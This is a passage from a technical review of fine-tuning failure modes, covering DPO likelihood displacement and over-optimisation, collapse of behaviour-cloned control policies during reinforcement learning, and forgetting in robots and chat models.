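The same team then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model being trained. A judge model ranked refusals above compliant answers, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

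The models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. On these pairs, DPO had to favour one refusal over another, much like favouring "No" over "Never", and probability moved from refusing to complying. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's tie-breaking choices did not cause the shift. The training aimed only at refusal, so the shift was not a trade-off between safety and helpfulness either.

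Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity prevented the fall and raised refusals above their starting rate, so including the other 95% did harm in this experiment. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. Both starting models had already been through alignment training, so they are not pure imitation policies, but the mechanism does not depend on that.

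Razin and colleagues also suggest that displacement may explain earlier reports that DPO tends to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. Only a few answers to a maths problem are correct, so almost any probability a correct answer loses goes to a wrong one. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not rerun those experiments to test it. Scores can also fall through forgetting, a separate process in which a model loses mathematical ability that its preference pairs never touched.

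### When a falling likelihood does no harm

A drop in the preferred answers' likelihood is a poor alarm by itself. Before DPO, engineers often run SFT on the preferred answers, so these answers resemble samples from $\pi_0$. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average log-ratio over them is then roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}\right]\approx-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

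which can't be positive. Any movement away from $\pi_0$ lowers the average, including movement toward better answers. In their summarisation experiments, quality first rose as the likelihood fell, and declined only later. The approximation is loose in practice. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, object that the preferred answers rarely follow the same distribution as the starting policy's own output.

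The likelihood of the preferred answers does not always fall. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model by DPO on pairs of its own answers, both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely. When they trained the larger Mistral-7B on pairs from UltraFeedback, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones became less likely. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the UltraFeedback answers differ more in meaning because they come from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. That agrees with the similarity account, although the two runs also differed in model size.

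The method can cause displacement, but usually doesn't. Razin and colleagues note that many teams have used DPO successfully for general instruction following, and all five DPO models in Galatolo and Beloucif's experiments beat their SFT checkpoints.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO is subject to over-optimisation even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation task, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ for each method. They used GPT-4 to measure how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

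As the policies moved further from $\pi_0$, their win rates generally rose and then fell. When training only weakly penalised moving away from $\pi_0$, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest model, when trained with IPO, hardly did. The curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to RL also matched these win rates, but a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ fit about equally well.

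Among models of the same size, the win rate had no discernible relationship to the loss or to how accurately the implicit reward ranked preference pairs. An engineer who stops training when the loss stops improving may therefore stop far too late. However, these win rates compare policies with the dataset's summaries, not with $\pi_0$.

Pipano and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same summarisation task, with a small $\beta$ of 0.01, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries of 512 posts with those of the starting model. The DPO model won 51.8% of the comparisons after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Further training on the same data therefore turned a marginal gain into a clear loss. Of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% became even less likely in each of the next three.

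### Changing the loss

The theorem about the weaker objective also suggests a remedy. If $t\log t$ lowers the probability of the answers in the data because its minimum is at $t=1/e$, one can replace it with a function whose minimum is at $t=1$ or above. Pipano and colleagues chose $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at $t=1$. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, replaces each log-ratio $\log t$ with $(\log t)/t$. A preferred answer at 1/55 of its starting probability then subtracts 218 from the difference in the loss, compared with 4 under DPO.

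The change also reduces how far the policy needs to move. With $\beta=0.01$, lowering the DPO loss on a pair to 0.05 requires the log-probability gap between the two answers to shift by about 300 nats. SquaredPO reaches the same loss when the log-probability of the rejected answer alone falls by about 4.3 nats.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
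| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

The figures are percentage win rates against the starting model, and χPO is an earlier loss with a stronger penalty. SquaredPO prevented the decline but barely improved on the starting model, and stopping DPO after one pass would have worked at least as well. The preferred answers still became less likely on average, though by much less than under DPO. Pipano and colleagues prove their condition necessary for resisting displacement but not sufficient, and the table of log-probabilities above shows why. In the case where both answers become less likely, the rejected answer falls so much further that the SquaredPO loss is practically zero. SquaredPO does not require both answers to fall, but it still allows it. The win rates come from one model and one dataset, with settings that the team did not tune for SquaredPO.

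### Preference pairs for driving and manipulation

In a driving experiment, training directly on preference pairs improved one measure of quality and worsened another. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) began with a policy that had learned by imitation to predict the paths of vehicles. The policy generated 12 possible paths for the car over the next five seconds in each of 2,037 scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that takes both images and text, picked the best path in each scene, and pairing it with each of the others gave 11 preference pairs. The team tested the policies on 479 other scenes, using a rater score and a trajectory error. The rater score, from 0 to 10, reflects how highly people had rated the human-annotated path that the prediction matched. The trajectory error is the average distance from the path that people rated highest.

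| Training | Rater score | Trajectory error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 7.29 | 3.11 |
| DPO on Gemini's choices | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation of the top-rated human path | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation and DPO on human preferences | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation and DPO on Gemini's choices | 8.16 | 2.88 |

Using DPO alone to train the policy to prefer the paths Gemini picked over the alternatives raised the rater score slightly but increased the error by 22%. Bad choices by Gemini do not seem to be the reason, because the paths it picked were closer to the top-rated human path than the policy's own most likely paths were, with an average error of 2.95 m against 3.19 m. Copying the chosen paths should therefore have reduced the error.

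Likelihood displacement, in which the loss improves while the chosen path becomes less likely, would explain this. It could have happened here because all 12 paths came from one policy in one scene, so many were probably similar. But Xu and colleagues do not report the likelihoods, so this is a conjecture. The measures may also account for part of the discrepancy, because a car that closely follows the second-best human path can earn a good rater score and still be metres away from the best one.

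Combining DPO with imitation improved both measures over the starting policy and over imitation alone. The paper doesn't state whether the two ran in sequence or together. If they ran together, the imitation term would have directly kept the probability of a good path from falling, as the SFT term did in the refusal experiment.

In robot manipulation, preference training usually compares a whole successful attempt with a whole failed one, which can penalize good actions. If a robot reaches for a cup correctly and then drops it, the loss lowers the probability of both the reach and the faulty grasp. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) divides each attempt into stages such as reaching, grasping, transporting and placing, and compares two attempts at a stage only if the earlier stages succeeded. Its pipeline runs imitation, then preference training, then online RL, and achieves success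 rates of 98.0% and 96.4% on two sets of simulated tasks. A pipeline that uses preference pairs can therefore produce a very good final policy. But because RL comes last, we can't tell from these figures how much the pairs improved the imitation policy, or whether RL repaired any damage they had done.

### Do fresh samples prevent the problem?

If output gets worse because probability moves to answers nobody has compared, an obvious remedy is to keep sampling answers from the current policy and comparing those. Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples help, most of all when good answers are rare under the starting policy. When the true reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the starting policy seldom gave, DPO on fresh samples learned faster and ended with a better policy than DPO on fixed pairs. When the reward favoured answers of typical length, the two did about equally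 well. Their explanation is that the loss quickly moves probability among the answers it compares, while sampling widens the range of answers available for comparison. They tested DPO with fresh samples on artificial tasks like these, not on human preferences.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, dispute that sampling itself produces the benefit. They agree that methods that use fresh samples usually perform better in practice. But the labels for those samples typically come from a reward model trained on the original comparisons, so sampling adds no information about what people want. They prove that RL on the reward model and DPO on the fixed pairs give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and both stages of training reach their exact optimum. This holds even when there are few comparisons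 and they cover little of the answer space.

Swamy and colleagues hypothesise that RL works better in practice than training directly on preference pairs because, for many tasks, a rule that recognises a good answer is simpler than a policy that writes one. The simpler rule is easier to learn from limited data, and RL then only has to search among the policies that are best for some simple rule. They don't treat this hypothesis as settled, but they say it has the least evidence against it.

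The two positions are easier to reconcile for displacement than for performance in general. When training shifts probability to a bad answer, fresh samples from the policy bring that answer up for comparison, but this helps only if the judge rates it as bad. A person or a reward model that generalises well can do so, whereas a reward model that shares the policy's error would rate the answer highly.

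Sampling the pairs from the policy before training is also not enough to prevent displacement. The pairs that badly weakened the refusals came from the same models that Razin and colleagues then trained, whereas DPO on pairs written by a variety of other models caused no displacement. A policy's own answers tend to resemble one another, and displacement is worst when the answers in a pair are similar. The team sampled only once, so further rounds during training might have picked up the model's compliant answers and trained it away from them.

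## Why do cloned control policies collapse in the first steps of reinforcement learning?

Cloned control policies often lose most of their skill soon after RL begins. This can happen even when the task reward is exactly right, because the policy follows its critic's predictions, which may be worthless at the start of RL. Training on preference pairs can go wrong for a different reason, because nothing scores the answers the policy drifts toward. A robot that learns by trial and error doesn't have that problem, since every attempt ends in success or failure and a simulator can tell which without error.

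### From a good clone to a failing one, update by update

Algorithms designed to need few robot attempts usually store every step in a memory and alternate between two updates on samples from it. Luo, Kay and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give these updates for TD3, a widely used method of this kind:

$$\text{critic:}\;\min_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-(r+\gamma\,\bar Q(s',\pi(s')))\big)^2\Big]\qquad\quad \text{actor:}\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big]$$

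Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The true reward enters only through $r$. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and the robot earns 1 for finishing and 0 at every other step. For 199 of those steps, the critic's training target is its own discounted forecast for the next step. The effect of the final reward has to spread backward through these targets, and until it reaches the earlier steps, the forecasts there mostly reflect the critic's initial weights.

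A toy task shows how this can affect a perfect clone. The robot chooses a single number and succeeds if that number is between 0.28 and 0.32.

1. The clone chooses 0.30 and always succeeds.
2. The critic starts with random weights. By chance, its forecast rises slightly as the number increases.
3. Each actor update follows that slope and raises the number by 0.01. (Common optimisers rescale their steps, so a faint slope can move the policy about as fast as a steep one.) After three updates the policy chooses 0.33 and always fails.
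4. The new data contain only failures. The critic learns that 0.33 is worth nothing, but it has no data showing that 0.30 is better, so the actor gets no direction back.

On a real task, an attempt can last hundreds of steps and the algorithm may update after every step, so the policy can change a lot before the first attempt ends. If the memory also holds the demonstrations, the critic can learn that 0.30 succeeds and 0.33 fails. The slope then points back toward 0.30, and the policy can recover with no change to the reward, which was already correct.

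The critic's forecast acts as a proxy reward here, and the actor exploits its errors just as a chat model exploits errors in a reward model. But the critic keeps learning from true outcomes during RL, whereas a reward model normally stays fixed. This helps explain why policy collapse is often temporary, while over-optimisation against a reward model gets worse with more training.

### Eleven manipulation tasks

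Palenicek and colleagues studied this on 11 simulated tasks that reward only success. Four used a dexterous hand and seven used a robot arm, with jobs such as placing a can, stacking cubes and making coffee. Each clone learned from 200 demonstrations, or 1,000 for stacking, and the team ran every method with ten random seeds.

When the rival methods recovered an expert clone's skill on the hand tasks, they needed 100,000 to a million interactions to do so. As in the toy task, recovery depended on what was in memory. Methods that kept the demonstrations and sampled them throughout training usually recovered, while methods without demonstrations consistently failed once they had lost the cloned skill.

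The team's own method, XQCfD, trains the critic on the demonstrations before RL begins, draws half of every batch from them, and penalises KL divergence from the clone. It also uses a policy network designed to act almost at random in situations unlike the demonstrations. An ordinary network's output in those situations is arbitrary, and the KL penalty would keep the policy close to that output. With these measures, the team saw little loss of skill when RL began, apart from a small drop on two tasks.

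XQCfD helped most when the clone was already strong. On the can task, where the clone was close to expert level, the strongest competing methods needed about a million more interactions to match XQCfD. On a hand task where the clone succeeded about 60% of the time, the difference was only 50,000 interactions. On the nut and mug tasks, where the clones succeeded 20–30% of the time, XQCfD had little advantage. It was the only method to succeed at all on coffee-making and stacking, but it improved the stacking clone by only 10%.

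Removing the KL penalty destroyed the cloned skill in 6 of the 11 tasks, and training never recovered. In the other five, the clone had a low success rate, and ordinary RL with demonstrations in memory was good enough. A weak clone has little skill to lose, and keeping the policy very close to it can hold back improvement.

This ablation complicates the explanation that random critics cause the collapse, because it suggests that a trained critic can also make the policy worse. The critic in XQCfD had already trained on the demonstrations, and as far as the paper describes, removing the penalty did not change that. One likely reason is that expert demonstrations contain few bad actions, so the critic has little data for estimating how bad the alternatives are.

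The ablation also replaced the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the clone, with the usual entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its actions. Some of the damage in the six failures may therefore come from adding the bonus. The critic doesn't account for all of the damage either. Palenicek and colleagues say it is unclear why these policies did not recover, since they still had the demonstrations in memory and other methods with the same data did learn.

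### A simulated treatment that stopped curing

The most abrupt collapse occurred in a simulation of chemotherapy. Dimitrov and Spigler (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, trained policies to set the dose of a drug that kills only the sensitive cells in a tumour. These cells compete with resistant ones for room, so killing them too early lets the resistant cells spread. Toxicity from the drug also accumulates. A cure requires the tumour to stay below 5% of its maximum size for 200 consecutive days, with resistant cells in the minority.

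The demonstrations came from a hand-built controller that gives no drug until competition has reduced the resistant cells below 100,000. It then gives the full dose as far as toxicity allows, and finally holds a quarter dose, at which the sensitive cells settle at 4–5% of the tumour's maximum size. The clone learned this schedule from 500 treatments and cured the simulated patient in all 30 test runs.

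Dimitrov and Spigler then fine-tuned the clone with SAC, a method similar to TD3 but with an entropy bonus, and with several variations.

| Fine-tuning method | Cure rate of the clone | Cure rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, five entropy weights from 0 to 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| TD3, with no entropy bonus | 100% | 0% |
| SAC with an imitation penalty, β = 0.1, 1 or 10 | 100% | 0% |
| SAC with random errors in the delivered dose | 40% | 0% |

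With accurate dosing, the cure rate fell to zero within 1,000 updates. After 30,000 updates, the SAC policy gave a low dose from the first day and held the tumour at roughly 30% of its maximum size throughout the 700-day simulation. The extent of the loss was clear only in comparison with a policy that cured everyone; compared with a simple dosing rule, the SAC policy might have looked like a competent way to manage a chronic disease.

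To find the cause, the researchers applied a collapsed policy's critic to the situations the controller met during a successful treatment. In 96% of them, the critic rated the collapsed policy's dose above the curative one. Across ten other starting conditions, the figure averaged 94.8%. The gap in forecasts averaged 0.35 while the controller was waiting and 1.83 in the maintenance phase, where the dose has to be precise.

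### Did the critic cause the collapse?

The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful policy could produce a similar one. The actor's updates push it toward actions the critic rates highly, so a trained actor's choices will usually score well with its own critic.

The critic's ranking may even be correct. Its forecast for a dose is based on the *current* policy taking over afterwards, and if the collapsed policy will never complete a cure, a single curative dose may only add toxicity and drug cost. One could test whether the critic was wrong by comparing its forecasts with the rewards that follow, but showing that its errors started the collapse would require making that comparison during the first 1,000 updates, while the policy could still cure. Dimitrov and Spigler examined the critic only after the collapse, and they acknowledge that their evidence is consistent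 with the critic having caused it but does not prove it.

Another possibility is that the reward favours managing the tumour over curing it. The reward gives bonuses for approaching the cure zone and suppressing resistant cells, and subtracts points for tumour size, drug use, toxicity and abrupt changes of dose. A cure adds 10,000 points, so curing probably earns more in total, but the paper doesn't report what either policy earns. If the collapsed policy earned more, then RL worked as intended and the failure is a case of over-optimising a proxy. Pilot runs with all the weights rescaled also collapsed, but the rescaling left the balance between the terms unchanged.

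SAC also failed when it didn't start from a cloned policy. The researchers trained it from random weights for 100,000 steps with each of three seeds, and it never cured a patient. Its final policies barely treated the tumour. So something about the task, the reward or the settings may make SAC fail in general, and starting from a clone may just make the failure visible.

The cure criterion probably also makes the collapse look more sudden. The maintenance dose keeps the sensitive cells at 4–5% of the tumour's maximum size, just under the 5% limit, so a slightly lower dose could break the 200-day run below the limit that counts as a cure. Small errors in the clone's observations of the patient reduced its cure rate from 100% to 5%. The first 1,000 updates may therefore have changed the policy only a little, although by 30,000 updates its behaviour was quite different.

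None of the fine-tuning variations gave the critic a better start, and the paper describes no critic pretraining. The researchers leave to future work two methods that might have helped: Cal-QL, which calibrates a critic's forecasts before RL, and RLPD, which trains on recorded and new data together. The imitation penalty may also have been too weak. At β = 10 it was similar in size to the reward for one step, while the forecasts it was weighed against add up rewards over hundreds of steps.

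### A direct test of critic quality

Deliberately making a critic worse tests causation more cleanly. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, did this with language models that play simple grid games, using PPO. In their setting, PPO compares the final result $G$ of an attempt with the critic's forecast $\hat V(s)$ for the situation, and makes actions more likely if the result beat the forecast. Because this forecast doesn't depend on the action, an error in it leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged but makes each one noisier. (Robotics versions of PPO often let the critic's forecast stand in for the later part of an attempt as well, and then errors can also change the direction.)

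Pan and colleagues measure a critic's usefulness by its *explained variance*:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G-\hat V(s))}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}=\frac{P_B-P_A}{P_B+R}$$

Here $P_A$ is the variance of the critic's error, $P_B$ is the variance of the true value across situations, and $R$ is the variance due to luck. If $P_A$ is larger than $P_B$, EV is negative, and subtracting a plain average would work better.

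On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, EV stayed low for about the first 150 training steps, while the updates were unusually large and the success rate was low and unstable. The researchers then added random noise to the predictions of a fully trained critic on another game, FrozenLake. Performance fell steadily as the noise increased, and the policy collapsed completely when the standard deviation reached 10. Training the critic alone for 200 steps before updating the policy made learning faster and steadier on both games.

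Bad forecasts can ruin a policy, but the noise that caused total collapse was about 20 times the typical size of a forecast, and an ordinary untrained critic did much less harm. On these games, even a critic that started badly was better than none. At its best, standard PPO raised success on Sokoban from 13.9% to 31.4%, while GRPO, which has no critic, reached only 15.6%.

### Trained critics can mislead as well

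Earlier robotics work found that policies can collapse even when the critic is far from random. In 2023, Luo and colleagues trained an actor and critic on recorded data from four simulated walking robots for 500,000 steps, using TD3 with an added imitation term. They then removed the imitation term and let the robots practise. On several datasets, performance dropped sharply as soon as practice began, most noticeably when the recordings came from a single policy and showed little variety. The researchers attribute the drop to a critic that overestimated the value of situations missing from its training data. Keeping a fixed share of recorded data in every batch did not prevent it. The policies usually recovered, and after 200,000 steps they matched or beat those that had kept the imitation term.

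Pessimism can cause the same problem. Some methods for learning from recorded data deliberately lower the forecasts for actions that the data do not support, so that the policy avoids them. This can make the forecasts too low overall. Suppose a recorded grasp has a true value of 0.6 but the critic forecasts 0.1. During practice the robot tries a clumsier grasp worth 0.3, and the critic learns its value correctly. The critic now rates the clumsier grasp three times as high as the recorded one, so the policy switches to it. *Cal-QL* (2023) addresses this by keeping the cautious forecasts from falling below the value of a reference policy.

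In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) discarded the recorded data before online training began. On a simulated kitchen task, two standard methods fell to nearly 0% success and never recovered. Cal-QL, which calibrates the critic's values, also dropped, and after recovering it struggled to get past its starting level. The researchers describe a "downward spiral" in which new attempts lead to unfamiliar situations where the cautious critic's value estimates are very low. Those estimates enter the training targets for earlier steps and lower the critic's values there too. By the time the critic recovers, the policy has lost its skill.

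Their remedy is WSRL, the method that later exploited the simulated door in Dodeja and colleagues' tests. It runs the starting policy unchanged for 5,000 steps and stores the results in memory before beginning ordinary RL. Without this warm-up, performance was worse or much less consistent. Filling the memory with the same number of recorded steps worked less well, which suggests that the critic needs data from the policy it is about to guide. WSRL still dipped at first in simulation but recovered quickly.

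On a real Franka arm, WSRL raised success at inserting a peg from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes spent collecting warm-up data. A competing method that trained from scratch with the same recordings in memory had no successes after 50 minutes. The starting policies in all these studies came from RL on recorded data rather than from cloning. A purely cloned policy usually has no critic, so it faces the problem described earlier, in which a new critic's predictions start out random.

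### Warming up the critic

Engineers now often freeze a cloned policy at the start of fine-tuning while the critic learns to evaluate it. *HuMBLE* (2026), a study of robot locomotion, warns that a randomly initialized critic can quickly erode a policy's learned style of movement. It therefore starts with the critic from an earlier teacher policy and trains only that critic for the first 5,000 iterations. *ADEPT* (2026), on dexterous insertion tasks, freezes the policy for 20 epochs after cloning, then trains it at one-hundredth of the pretraining learning rate.

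If a frozen policy always takes the cloned action, the critic learns how well that action works but not whether a slightly different one would be better or worse. The actor's next update depends on that comparison. *Athena-WBC* (2026), a humanoid controller, therefore adds random noise to the frozen policy's actions during warm-up, so that the critic also trains on nearby actions.

### Does pretraining the critic help?

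Several studies from 2026 found that training the critic on recorded data before RL helps less than one might expect if a random critic causes the collapse. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, fine-tuned the same cloned policies with a pretrained critic and with a random one on six simulated manipulation tasks. Pretraining made little or no difference, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Any early lead it gave disappeared as training went on.

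This doesn't mean a random critic is safe. The team's main algorithm, EXPO, trains the cloned policy only by imitation and adds a second network that makes small edits to its actions. At each step, the critic chooses among several of the clone's proposals and their edited versions. A bad critic can choose poorly among these, but it can't move the policy far from what the clone would do. TD3 and SAC lack this protection. Pretraining also gave no meaningful benefit with RLPD, which is closer to SAC, so the result does not depend entirely on EXPO.

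The researchers suggest that a critic pretrained on the clone's behaviour learns to predict what happens if the clone stays in control, whereas successful RL needs predictions for a better policy that doesn't yet exist. To test this, they built a clone with nearly 100% success and compared its critic with the critics of fully trained RL policies. Even with this clone, the critics ranked some pairs of actions differently, though they agreed on many. Three methods that used only recorded data to push the pretrained critic toward a better policy did not close the gap.

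Narrow data make this worse. If the recordings contain essentially one action for each situation, the critic can fit them perfectly with a forecast that ignores the action:

$$Q(s,a)\approx V(s)$$

The critic will have low training error but contain almost no information about which action to prefer. Dong and colleagues found that critics trained on data from a single policy made predictions that hardly varied between actions. This could also explain why XQCfD's pretrained critic did not keep the cloned policy from getting worse once the KL penalty was removed.

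Other results suggest that keeping an old critic can hurt fine-tuning. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained only the policy, by cloning, and then briefly trained a new critic on the recorded data, for 0.5% of total training. Across eight groups of simulated tasks, this matched or beat the usual practice of carrying over a critic trained on the recordings. On one puzzle task, its final success rate was about 70%, compared with less than 40% for the usual method. Li and colleagues argue that training on recordings full of failed or mediocre attempts makes a critic's forecasts persistently low, and that a new critic doesn't start with those low forecasts. But the two methods also start from different policies, since the usual one trains its policy with help from the critic and theirs uses cloning alone,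 so the new critic may not explain all of the improvement.

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested whether a critic could carry over to new tasks. They trained one on 64 simulated picking tasks, then used it in new scenes and with new objects to choose among 32 actions proposed by a frozen policy. The pretrained critic began with a much higher success rate than a randomly initialized one, but lost its lead after one round of practice and did worse from then on. The researchers suggest that the pretrained critic may have lost some of its ability to learn, but they did not test this.

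These studies mostly measure how fast a policy improves and how well it finally performs, but a pretrained critic could still be useful for reducing the early drop in performance. On a physical arm, even a temporary advantage early in training may prevent the attempts that damage the gripper. PPO, an on-policy method, can show the same kind of drop as off-policy methods like TD3. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that on two simulated walking robots, returns fell below the expert's level in the first 200,000 of a million PPO steps.

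### Data from more than one policy

If the trouble with pretraining is narrow data, more varied data should help. Dong and colleagues trained several extra policies on the same demonstrations as the clone, let all of them attempt the task, and added the results to the data the critic learns from. The policies imitated the same behaviour, but small differences between them gave the critic alternatives to compare. The extra attempts take robot time, but fine-tuning performance was on average 1.26 times as high as with ordinary critic pretraining. Using more policies generally helped even when the total number of attempts stayed the same, so variety mattered as well as quantity.

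*S3AC* (2026) reports an example from language models in which only 5.0% of the initial policy's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 training steps. A critic trained only on the initial policy's answers will learn to predict that very long answers nearly always fail, which is badly wrong for the policy that RL later produces. A critic pretrained on answers from policies of different strengths made better predictions early in training, and the model it guided learned faster and reached a higher final performance. The two critics also received different amounts of data, so variety may not account for the whole difference.

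Training a policy to imitate its own recent behaviour can cause the same lack of variety during RL. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) studied policies that were still trained with an imitation loss during RL after the original recordings were gone, so they imitated their own latest attempts. Their actions became less and less varied, the robot stayed in a shrinking part of its surroundings, and the critic could no longer distinguish good situations from bad ones. Switching off the imitation loss when RL began kept the data varied and let the policy continue improving.

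## Why does fine-tuning damage abilities that the feedback never tested?

A correct reward and a good critic can guide a policy only in the situations it is practising. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so an update that improves its behaviour in one situation usually changes its behaviour in others. If the policy gets no feedback in those other situations, nothing corrects the change. The resulting loss of ability is called forgetting. It can occur in skills unrelated to the training or in a later part of the task the policy is learning.

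### Two rooms and one set of weights

Suppose a robot must move right through a near room and then left through a far room. Its starting policy has learned only the far room. In both rooms, the robot moves right with probability $\sigma(w\,o+b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are the policy's only weights. The observation $o$ is $-c$ in the near room and $+c$ in the far room, so the rooms look more different as $c$ grows.

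Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues trained a policy of this form in a small grid world where the agent fetches an apple and carries it home (*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, 2024). The table shows the formula's results for a policy that starts with both weights at zero. The policy first learns by gradient descent to move left in the far room 98% of the time, then practises in the near room until it moves right there 95% of the time.

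| Chance of the correct move | Rooms look different ($c=1$) | Rooms look similar ($c=0.25$) |
|---|---|---|
| Near room, before and after practice | 50% → 95% | 3% → 95% |
| Far room, before and after practice | 98% → 98% | 98% → 15% |

When the rooms look different, the changes to $w$ and $b$ cancel out in the far room. When they look similar, most of the change goes into $b$, which has the same effect in both rooms. The robot gets no feedback from the far room until it can cross the near one, and by then it has lost most of its skill in the far room. In the grid world, forgetting was worse when $c$ was small. It was also worse when the apple was further away, because the agent then reached the second half of the task less often early in training.

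Wołczyk and colleagues name two conditions that lead to this. In a *state coverage gap*, the starting policy, like the robot above, is good at the later part of a task but has never learned the earlier part. In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the policy has learned a reasonable version of the whole task, but small early mistakes keep it from getting far. RL then trains it mostly on the opening, and its ability on the rest decays. A cloned policy is especially prone to the second condition because it rarely copies its expert perfectly and its errors add up over a long task.

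### NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a four-stage robot task

The cloning gap had its largest measured effect in NetHack, a computer game about exploring a randomly generated dungeon. The starting policy learned by behaviour cloning from 115 billion recorded steps of play by AutoAscend, a rule-based program that plays the game well. The clone scored about 5,200 points but rarely left the first level, whereas AutoAscend goes much deeper. The team then fine-tuned the clone with a version of PPO, using the game's score as the reward.

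The experiments compared plain fine-tuning with three ways of retaining the cloned skill. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most to the cloned policy. *Kickstarting* penalises KL divergence from the cloned policy in the situations the current policy visits. The third method applies the same kind of penalty to situations from AutoAscend's recorded games, so the policy keeps training on levels it no longer reaches.

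| Policy | Score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned starting policy | 5,218 | – |
| RL from random weights | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with rehearsal of recorded games | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning cut the clone's score by nearly 90%, leaving it below that of a policy trained without demonstrations. The team had trained the critic alone for 500 million steps before letting the policy change, so an untrained critic does not explain the drop. The entropy bonus may explain some of it, since the team turned the bonus off only in the three runs with a retention method. But the final scores of those three runs, none of which used the bonus, ranged from 3,976 to 10,588 points, so the choice of retention method clearly mattered.

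Kickstarting gave the best score even though it can't protect skills in places the policy never visits. NetHack has a branch of box-pushing puzzles called Sokoban, which players reach only deeper in the dungeon. Solving them brings useful equipment later but no immediate points. When the team started policies directly in these puzzles, the kickstarted policy struggled to keep the skill, while the policy that rehearsed recorded games kept it better.

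The other two experiments tested the state coverage gap, using starting policies trained with RL rather than cloning. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game about exploring a temple, the policy first learned to play from Room 7 onward and then had to play from Room 1. During plain fine-tuning, its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching that room again, but never returned to its original level. Rehearsal kept the success rate stable and led to a higher final score.

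The robot task had four stages: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, unplugging a peg and pushing an object around a wall. The starting policy had mastered the last two. Plain fine-tuning did hardly better than training from random weights, while fine-tuning with rehearsal completed all four stages 80% of the time. Each stage had its own output layer, so the stages interfered through the hidden layers they shared. After 100,000 steps of plain fine-tuning, the policy's success at pushing the object around the wall had dropped to zero, even though it still gave a high probability to many of the right actions. It eventually relearned the stage, but with a different way of doing it.

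### The alignment tax in chat models

The same problem occurs in language models in a different form. The prompts in a training set don't depend on what the model does, so the model can't get stuck in the equivalent of the near room. But the prompts cover only a small part of what the model can do, and its other abilities go untested, as behavior in the far room did.

OpenAI reported this kind of loss in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT. After RL on human preferences, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation from French to English. The paper calls this an *alignment tax*: the price in general ability of making a model do what people want. The remedy was to mix the RL updates with updates on ordinary text from pretraining. In effect, this adds a term to the objective:

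$$\text{penalised reward}\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The added term falls when the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, so it discourages changes that the preference data would never reveal. Rehearsing recorded games in NetHack works the same way. The mixture greatly reduced the losses, though it did not remove all of them, and it did not lower labellers' preference for the model's answers. Because the baseline was again GPT-3, the measured tax reflects SFT and RL together.

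### Thirty points lost on one task, almost none on another

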